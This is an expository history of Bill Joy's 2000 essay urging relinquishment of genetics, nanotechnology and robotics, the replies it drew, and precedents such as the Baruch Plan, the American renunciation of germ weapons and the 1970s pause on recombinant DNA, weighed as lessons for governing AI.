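# Bill Joy's 2000 case for relinquishing AI, the Baruch Plan and Asilomar as precedents, and the replies

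## The people, the technologies and the question in 2000

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge because the resulting technologies could end the human species. He was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated as GNR, and he included artificial intelligence in robotics. He called his remedy relinquishment and supported it with cases from the history of nuclear and biological weapons.

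Replies to Joy came from promoters of nanotechnology, an inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed him, a philosopher of technological progress and, a little later, the first people who tried to work out how to make advanced AI safe. Most of them expected roughly the same technologies as Joy, but they disagreed about what to do. Much of the disagreement was about whether a society can decide not to build something, and what past attempts show.

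### Joy and the people who answered

Joy wrote as a computing insider. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had led the design of a version of the Unix operating system that became a standard in universities, and in 1982 he left to co-found Sun. He became its chief scientist in 1998, according to a profile by Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*. He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, according to Karin's (2000) column on the stir the essay was causing. By October Joy was giving a follow-up talk or writing a follow-up article at least once a week. His reputation was in computing, though. He described himself as a generalist, "more a computer architect than a scientist", and relied on what others had told him about genetics and nanotechnology.

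One of those others was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur who had built the first reading machine for the blind. Joy dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast that people would merge with their machines and come close to immortality. Kurzweil, too, was well established. He held the 1999 National Medal of Technology for work on voice recognition and other inventions that USPTO's *1999 Laureates* credits with helping disabled people. President Clinton presented it at the White House on 14 March 2000, according to Kurzweil Technologies. Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*.

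K. Eric Drexler had made nanotechnology a public subject. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything, one atom at a time. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, to get people discussing the consequences before the technology arrived. The institute ran conferences, published a newsletter and awarded a prize. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the institute's November 1998 meeting, which drew about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories. Few of the experimenters accepted Drexler's own vision. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought enthusiasm for it had, if anything, declined since the start as real expertise in making very small structures grew.

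Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, England, spoke for a more general optimism. He and Tom Bell had formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, and it ran a journal, conferences and busy email lists until it closed in 2006 (Extropy Institute, *Next Steps*). The word "extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Observer (1995) found that the Extropians included computer programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. The movement usually calls this ambition transhumanism.

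Eliezer Yudkowsky, mostly self-educated, came out of the same circle. On 27 July 2000, three months after Joy's essay, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" here means the moment when greater-than-human intelligence comes into being.) The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", one of the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish. Yudkowsky concluded only between 2000 and 2003 that making such an AI share human values was a problem in its own right. He later wrote some of the most careful objections to relinquishment.

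These people read one another's work. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' mailing list and rushed out a paper on AI design in May 2000 in time for a Foresight gathering. The replies to Joy therefore came largely from a small community that shared his belief that these technologies would become powerful. People who thought molecular assemblers were impossible had less reason to reply.

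### What GNR meant

Joy grouped the three fields together because of one property, self-replication, which is the ability of an organism or a machine to copy itself. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, something that copies itself can turn a single accident into many. If a replicator copies itself once an hour, and each copy does the same, there are about a thousand after ten hours, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty, provided that nothing stops them and the raw material lasts. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying of messages was a familiar nuisance. At worst it brought down a machine or a network, but in the new fields the copies would spread through the physical world.

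Of the three technologies, only genetic engineering had self-reproducing products on sale in 2000, namely crops. According to figures Joy cited, more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn contained genes from other forms of life. The public quarrel was over food, but Joy had a narrower fear, that the same skills would let a government, a terrorist or a careless laboratory make a new plague.

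"Nanotechnology" had two meanings. To most chemists and physicists it meant making and studying very small structures, such as carbon tubes a few atoms across. Drexler and the Foresight Institute meant molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with molecular machines. The proposal centred on the "assembler", a robot of molecular size that could position atoms and build more assemblers. Assemblers would have to build more of themselves to produce useful quantities in a reasonable time, and this ability might reduce the cost of almost any product to very little. Nobody had come close to making an assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) described full development as "still decades away", whereas Joy thought the decisive breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years.

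"Gray goo" is the accident that follows if such a machine escapes. Drexler had described tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything. They would outcompete real bacteria, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. Joy explained that the term conveys how something able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

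The timetable for all this came from Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel had observed that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, and the trend had held for decades. Dixon notes that the clock speed of common processors had risen from 5 to 1,000 megahertz in twenty years. Joy, who had helped to design three processor families, had expected the trend to run into physical limits around 2010. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist friend told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. He now expected another 30 years of growth and, by 2030, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

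### Robots that did not yet exist

Robots in 2000 were feeble. In his December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Hans Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide, most of them factory carts that followed wires under the floor. The companies that made them were struggling or had gone out of business. Research machines did better. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Moravec's university, Carnegie Mellon, had crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 percent of the way, and programs were getting better at recognising text and speech. Moravec still rated the computers of the day as roughly equal to an insect's nervous system.

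Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which contains a thin layer of nerve tissue that detects edges and movement. He knew from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do the same job. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as that layer, and scaling up by weight gives about 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain, at least a million times what a typical personal computer could do. Moravec expected engineers to close the gap in 30 or 40 years, with lizard-like household robots by 2010 and a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Kurzweil thought a personal computer would have the processing power of a brain by about 2020.

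In this debate, "robotics" refers to forecasts like these rather than to factory carts. To Joy, an intelligent robot was a machine that could do people's work for them, and he thought it was a small step from there to a "robot species" that makes improved copies of itself and competes with humans for the resources they need to live. His argument depends on the machine being more capable than people and hardly at all on its having a body, so a later writer would simply call it advanced AI.

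Joy's case was weakest in its move from computing power to intelligence. He admitted that in designing software and processors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that the prospect had always seemed very far off. A projection about hardware changed his view. Moravec acknowledged that if the underlying assumption was false, researchers would some day find skills that robots could not acquire even with as much computing power as a brain. He saw no evidence of such a barrier. Nobody could test the assumption in 2000, so readers who accepted the danger from AI had to rely largely on the hardware projection.

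### Four ways of holding back

People have used several quite different arrangements to restrain a technology, and the participants in this debate often slid from one to another.

Joy defines relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". A single country can do it alone. In his best example, President Nixon (1969) renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States on 25 November 1969, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. He set no end date and did not wait for any other government to do the same. He kept research on defence and immunisation, so the country gave up a kind of weapon but continued to study the diseases, which falls somewhat short of relinquishment as Joy defines it.

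A moratorium is a temporary halt, meant to end when stated conditions are met. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight other American biologists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about the new technique of splicing together genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, though they could not compel anyone to comply. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow the pause.

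An arms control treaty binds states to one another. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, governments agree never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has 189 parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A state that suspects another of cheating can take the matter to the Security Council, and any state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention has no provisions for verifying that parties comply. A treaty can therefore exist without inspectors, though Joy assumed that giving up GNR technologies would require them.

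Voluntary guidelines do not stop work by themselves. They set out how to do it safely, and people choose whether to follow them. The Foresight Institute published a set for molecular nanotechnology on 14 June 2000, two months after Joy's essay. The line between guidelines and regulation is not sharp. One company president who endorsed the Foresight guidelines wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them. The American rules on gene splicing work in much the same way, since laboratories that receive money from the National Institutes of Health must comply, while private companies have done so by choice.

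Joy used "relinquishment" for nearly all of this, including Nixon's decision, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and the 1946 proposal that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Because the term covers such different arrangements, evidence about one does not carry over to the rest. The failure of a treaty between rivals, for example, is little evidence about whether a country can renounce a weapon alone. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists everywhere observed the gene-splicing pause. The pause lasted about seven months and ended in rules for resuming the work, so it is good evidence that researchers can stop temporarily but much weaker evidence that they can stop permanently.

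### The precedents in order

Whether a society can decide not to build something depends partly on verification and partly on separability, meaning how far dangerous work can be told apart from harmless work in the same field. Joy thought that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling the two apart. Past cases differ a good deal in both respects.

The *Wired* essay mentions the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, but not Asilomar, the 1975 conference that ended the gene-splicing pause. Other texts brought Asilomar into the debate as a precedent.

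The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* dates the United Nations vote on Baruch's proposal to 31 December 1946. But the reporter Peter Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, filed his account of the vote on 30 December and used the words "adopted today", so the earlier date is safer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March 1946 | A US government committee forwards the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for an international authority to own and run all dangerous atomic work |
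| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American version, with penalties that no country can veto, to the United Nations |
| 30 December 1946 | The UN Atomic Energy Commission backs its main principles by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons for the United States |
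| 10 April 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 26 July 1974 | Eleven biologists call for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments |
| 24–27 February 1975 | The Asilomar conference replaces the pause with safety rules |
| 26 March 1975 | The Biological Weapons Convention enters into force |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; the Foresight Institute opens |
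| 1990 | More and Bell form the Extropy Institute |
| Autumn 1998 | Joy meets Kurzweil |
| February 1999 | A workshop in Monterey, California, drafts the basis of the Foresight guidelines |
| April 2000 | *Wired* publishes Joy's essay |
| 14 June 2000 | The Foresight Institute releases its guidelines |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes a first long treatment of "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed to have and keep goals that benefit people |

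## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and why it failed

The Baruch Plan is the earliest and most ambitious of the precedents. In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international body took over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere. The Soviet Union did not agree, and the two countries entered an arms race. Joy counted the offer as an attempt at relinquishment, but its designers intended something rather different, which affects how much one can conclude from its failure.

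The United States committed itself to international control of atomic energy before it had worked out a plan. In November 1945 it declared, with Britain and Canada, that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson then recruited five consultants to develop a proposal for the American delegate. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its leading physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,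 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which they called "a place to begin".

### Ownership in place of inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to catch cheats, although they had started with that idea. Most of the steps in atomic work are the same whether its purpose is peaceful or military. A reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so an inspector who visits one has to establish what its operators intend to do later.

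Inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need about 300 of them, checking people as well as meters, and able scientists would not want the job. An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind, and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. The consultants worried most about rivalry. If every country ran its own reactors under a promise not to make bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

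They proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ores, and run all the plants that made bomb material. Nobody else could lawfully do any of this. An inspector who found a uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would not have to ask what it was for, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspection would mostly mean searching for unauthorised mining, and the Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of it as part of their ordinary work.

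All this depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive, but only by someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. Both occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so a body that controlled the ores would control every later stage of production. Barnard and colleagues admitted control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, as one high official had reportedly predicted it soon would.

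The plan therefore asked nations to give up the right to do certain things separately, but it was not relinquishment in the sense of limiting the pursuit of knowledge. The consultants knew of proposals to suppress the whole field and outlaw further research, and thought these "doomed to failure". Under the plan, even research on atomic explosives would continue inside the Authority, because a controlling body that stopped learning would not recognise a new danger.

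### The line between safe and dangerous

The scheme also had to separate the Authority's work from everyone else's. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three problems in making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and turning these into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it was an early step. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors counted as safe, and nations, universities and companies could have them under licence.

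Large power reactors fell in between. The consultants would let nations run them on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not, by any method then known, in a bomb. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so removing the added one would take a large and complex plant. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted one reactor's fuel would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But these safe reactors would depend on dangerous ones to make their fuel. For each kilowatt the safe reactors generated, the dangerous ones would generate about one, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

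Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. The consultants conceded that better methods might defeat it, and they expected the line between safe and dangerous to move. The government published the report on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the bomb project, had convened the project's leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Bernard Baruch told the United Nations in June that the public seemed to have overestimated it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the idea was highly speculative and that history has not borne it out. Without denaturing, most power reactors would count as dangerous, and the Authority would have to either run nearly the whole industry or accept much shorter warning of a bomb.

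The plan promised only that other countries would have warning. The Authority could not defend its plants against the country where they stood, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Its plants and stockpiles would therefore be spread among the nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs, and everyone would know at once. Barnard and colleagues reckoned that the offender would still need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war, but Baruch thought it might have one bomb in 12 months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret.

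The consultants left the timetable to negotiation but fixed some of the order. Control of raw materials had to come first, then control of production plants, and control of the bombs could come last. Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. American secrets would also be released in stages. The committee thought the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that could build a bomb within five years. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the existing plants would still be in Tennessee and Washington State, and the United States would still be ahead.

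### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic matters, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, nevertheless kept most of that report, including the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the movable line.

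Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without its licence. The consultants had relied on clear danger signals and left each nation to decide how to respond. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach as transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punitive action. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch asked for an exception confined to atomic matters, so that no veto would "protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

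Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the nations had agreed on a system of control, put it into effect and set punishments for violations. Meanwhile the Authority would be surveying the world's uranium, which meant sending foreigners across Soviet territory. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the survey results and then withdraw, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

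### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate presented a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) called for all states to ban the bomb first and to destroy existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement, and the great powers would keep their veto. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, quoted Gromyko as telling the Commission, "The veto should be retained in any circumstances."

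The draft left punishment to each country's own laws, which seemed to mean no punishment at all. In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that this was a misreading and that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In remarks carried by the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he argued that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants also distrusted inspection, but they had concluded that nations should therefore not run dangerous plants at all.

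The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes papers from Stalin's files that show the Soviet position shifting that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked Baruch's plan at the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly. By 9 November Stalin had approved a further Soviet proposal, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the veto would still apply.

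The reporter Kihss, covering the Commission's vote on 30 December, described the veto over punishments as the only major point on which the twelve governments differed. The Department of Energy says the Soviet Union abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. These accounts could both be right if the Soviet Union objected less to the principle of control than to the timing of control, since the Commission's plan did outlaw the bomb, but only as part of a working control system. The draft findings that Gromyko cabled to Moscow that month, now in the Wilson Center's archive, describe a ban as essential to any control system but insufficient by itself.

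The vote did not settle the matter, because the Commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. In 1948 the United States, with the support of most of the Commission, proposed suspending the Commission's work. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, objected in the Security Council debate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

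### Who or what was to blame

Baruch is the easiest person to blame for the plan's failure, and his critics blamed him at the time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his stand on the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide whether to go to war regardless of any UN vote. Baruch told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he left himself little room to compromise on it. Truman soon regretted appointing him. Kihss's account of the December vote is probably the best contemporary evidence that Baruch's stand was to blame, because it suggests that the rest of the plan might have been negotiable.

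The Soviet Union had equally strong reasons to refuse the version Baruch inherited. Like Baruch's plan, the consultants' version would have given geologists access to any region and let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil whatever their purpose. Baruch made an unattractive offer worse and may have lost the United States some goodwill, but Stalin would probably have rejected the offer even without Baruch's changes.

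Stalin's own bomb programme is a stronger explanation. He began a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe draw on doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. He seems not to have feared an arms race, because he expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying, some forty years later, that he was sure Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was a loyal official speaking long after the events, and he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which also supports those who blame Washington. The cables of 1946 show that Stalin and Molotov took great care over their position at the United Nations, but Holloway argues that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. They also had an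 interest in denying the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose.

American officials were not eager to give up the bomb. Many wanted it to offset the Soviet army in Europe once American forces had gone home, and some thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. They also expected the American monopoly to last. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to exploit poor ore, and he later compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Secrecy made the overconfidence worse, since hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the American arsenal was. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

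Scholars disagree about how sincere the offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants believed in their plan, but they think the administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and negotiated afterwards for propaganda. Shane Maddock, a historian they cite, argues that Baruch designed his version as a propaganda ploy from the start. Others attribute more ordinary motives to him, such as vanity, a wish to protect private industry and a fear of being cheated. Readers can't tell from the text of the speech which view is right, because a cautious negotiator and an insincere one would both have put the American concessions last.

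Trust between the former allies had also collapsed. They were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet atomic spies. Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened attitudes in Moscow. These quarrels made every clause look suspect, but two of the difficulties would have troubled friendlier governments as well. First, when only one side has the bomb, any sequence of steps for carrying out the plan leaves somebody exposed for a time. Second, inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where Soviet plants and military sites were, which a country fearing attack wants to hide. Zaidi and Dafoe cannot imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied the United States without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

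### Whether any version could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to produce it. Clearer policy and a better negotiator would probably not have changed the result. They list circumstances that might have, though none was close to happening. The powers might have been equal in both atomic and conventional arms, for example, or their interests in Europe and Asia might have clashed less. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also list a successful American attack on the Soviet atomic programme, which would have meant control by force rather than by agreement. They add that an agreement, even if reached, might soon have broken down.

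This seems right about 1946, though the evidence is lopsided. Historians know far more about the arguments in Washington than about those in Moscow, where Stalin made the decisions and left few explanations. Nobody tested the Acheson–Lilienthal version in negotiation, so the belief that it too would have failed rests on Stalin's actions at the time and the Soviet dislike of inspectors.

If the failure had so many causes, it is weaker evidence for a general rule than people often suppose. It does not prove that states will never hand a dangerous technology to an international body, since the two main parties were rivals on the edge of the Cold War and one was already racing to build the weapon. It also does not show which obstacle would be enough by itself to defeat a plan in better conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are studying a single case, so they put more weight on how officials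 reasoned than on the outcome.

### The Plan as a lesson for AI

People drew lessons from the Plan long before they applied it to AI. In the 1970s the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the reasons for the Plan's failure as instructive for the coming strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind, and their first finding is more encouraging than the Plan's failure would suggest. Within a year of Hiroshima, a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon had adopted a proposal to hand it over as official policy. They attribute this decision, which would have seemed naive in ordinary times, to public fear of the bomb, the memory of a terrible war, the new international institutions of the time and the organised support of scientists.

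They also found that support of this kind can be shallow, and that some supporters expect never to have to follow through. Secrecy leaves officials arguing from bad information. Experts can shape a proposal, as Oppenheimer did, and then lose control of it to people with better political connections. Trying to cooperate also carries risks, including losing a technological lead to a partner who cheats.

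Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge limits to the comparison. States owned and paid for early atomic technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and its economic uses are already widespread. Atomic tests are hard to hide, and controlling the supply of nuclear materials disrupts industry relatively little. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they saw no such plateau for AI. AI had also produced nothing like Hiroshima to convince doubters. Writing in 2021, they thought some other differences favoured agreement, since the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and their relations were less zero-sum.

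They also observe that control is easier when people can cleanly and verifiably separate dangerous uses from productive ones. Uranium made this possible at the mine for the consultants of 1946, but they still had to rely on denaturing at later stages. Anyone who proposes the same arrangement for AI needs something that, like uranium, allows this separation, and should be suspicious of any technical fix that, like denaturing, becomes essential to the plan before anyone has shown that it works.

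More recent writing on the Plan and AI tends to recommend less ambitious measures. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone, and calls for AI governance proposals that make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, though the post expresses uncertainty about which lessons matter most. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one Baruch proposed, which states created in 1957 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, and the agency did not take it away from them. Partial measures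 were easier to agree on in part because they required less of the countries that already had the weapon.

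## Two precedents from biology, 1969 to 1976

The Baruch Plan needed rival governments to act together, and they did not. In two later cases from biology, people stopped something they thought was dangerous. The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, and molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, just when 25 years of effort had finally paid off, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Earlier that year Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. It was the government's first in more than 15 years, according to the written statement that accompanied Nixon's decision, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies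 and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents.

Document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird also wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it combined two separate programmes. Nixon's decision treated the two separately. He promised that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons, which left it free to keep them for retaliation, but he gave up biological weapons altogether.

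Nixon's stated reason, in his spoken remarks, was that germ weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics and harm to future generations. Such a weapon could easily hurt the country that used it. He also hoped other countries would follow the American example, and he backed a draft treaty that Britain had presented three months earlier and only Canada had so far supported.

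Soon after the ban, the New York Times reported that government agencies disagreed over whether toxins, the poisons that living things make, counted as chemical or biological weapons. In February 1970 the government added toxins to the ban, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile.

This is good evidence that a government can give up a working weapon without waiting for a treaty or inspectors. It is weaker evidence about weapons that a government thinks it needs, because Nixon doubted that anyone could control the effects of germ weapons, and the United States still had nuclear and chemical ones.

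### The convention and the Soviet programme

The final treaty was weaker than Britain's original draft, as Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, described in testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain had wanted to ban research and provide for on-site inspection, but the final text did neither. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971, then worked out that text with the United States.

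At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme violated the convention from 1975, when the treaty entered into force.

Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in 1973 and which passed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It had about forty sites, including a dozen major complexes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. About half the staff developed new weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB among the participants.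 In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. When Alibek delivered the official denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew that none of it was true.

Inspectors might have found the largest production plants, but laboratories would have been much harder to judge, because vaccine makers and weapons makers may grow the same organisms and the convention allowed research. The consultants of 1946 had met the same problem with reactors. They could propose control of uranium instead, but growing germs requires no scarce raw material that an authority could own.

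Soviet motives are harder to establish. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to a summary of their book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme. But most of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, and even its managers lacked the clearances to learn about top-level decisions, according to a paper from the National Defense University.

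The American renunciation and the treaty therefore have different weaknesses. Nixon acted on what he thought the weapons were worth to the United States, so his decision could stand whatever the Soviet Union did, but it bound nobody else. A suspicious rival with no way to check it might not even believe it. The convention bound other states on paper. The Soviet expansion began before the convention, so the convention cannot have caused it, but it also failed to stop it, and for years the other parties had no reliable way to find out. Joy praised the renunciation of biological weapons in 2000, and American conduct supports his argument better than Soviet conduct does.

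### The warning about recombinant DNA

The pause in gene splicing began with doubts about a single experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a virologist, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was angry at first, but after talking to colleagues and friends he could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. By early 1972 he had shelved it.

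Hardly anyone else could have done it at that time, because the original method of joining DNA from different organisms took six enzymes. Mertz told the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that probably no other laboratory had all six. She found a simpler method that needed only two, and suddenly a bright high school student could make recombinant DNA, as biologists call the joined molecules. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, went further and got bacteria to copy DNA from another species.

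Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of private scientific meetings. About 130 people attended, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). One remarked that they could now join any DNA they liked. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Those who stayed agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study group. A smaller majority wanted to make the request public, and *Science* printed it that September.

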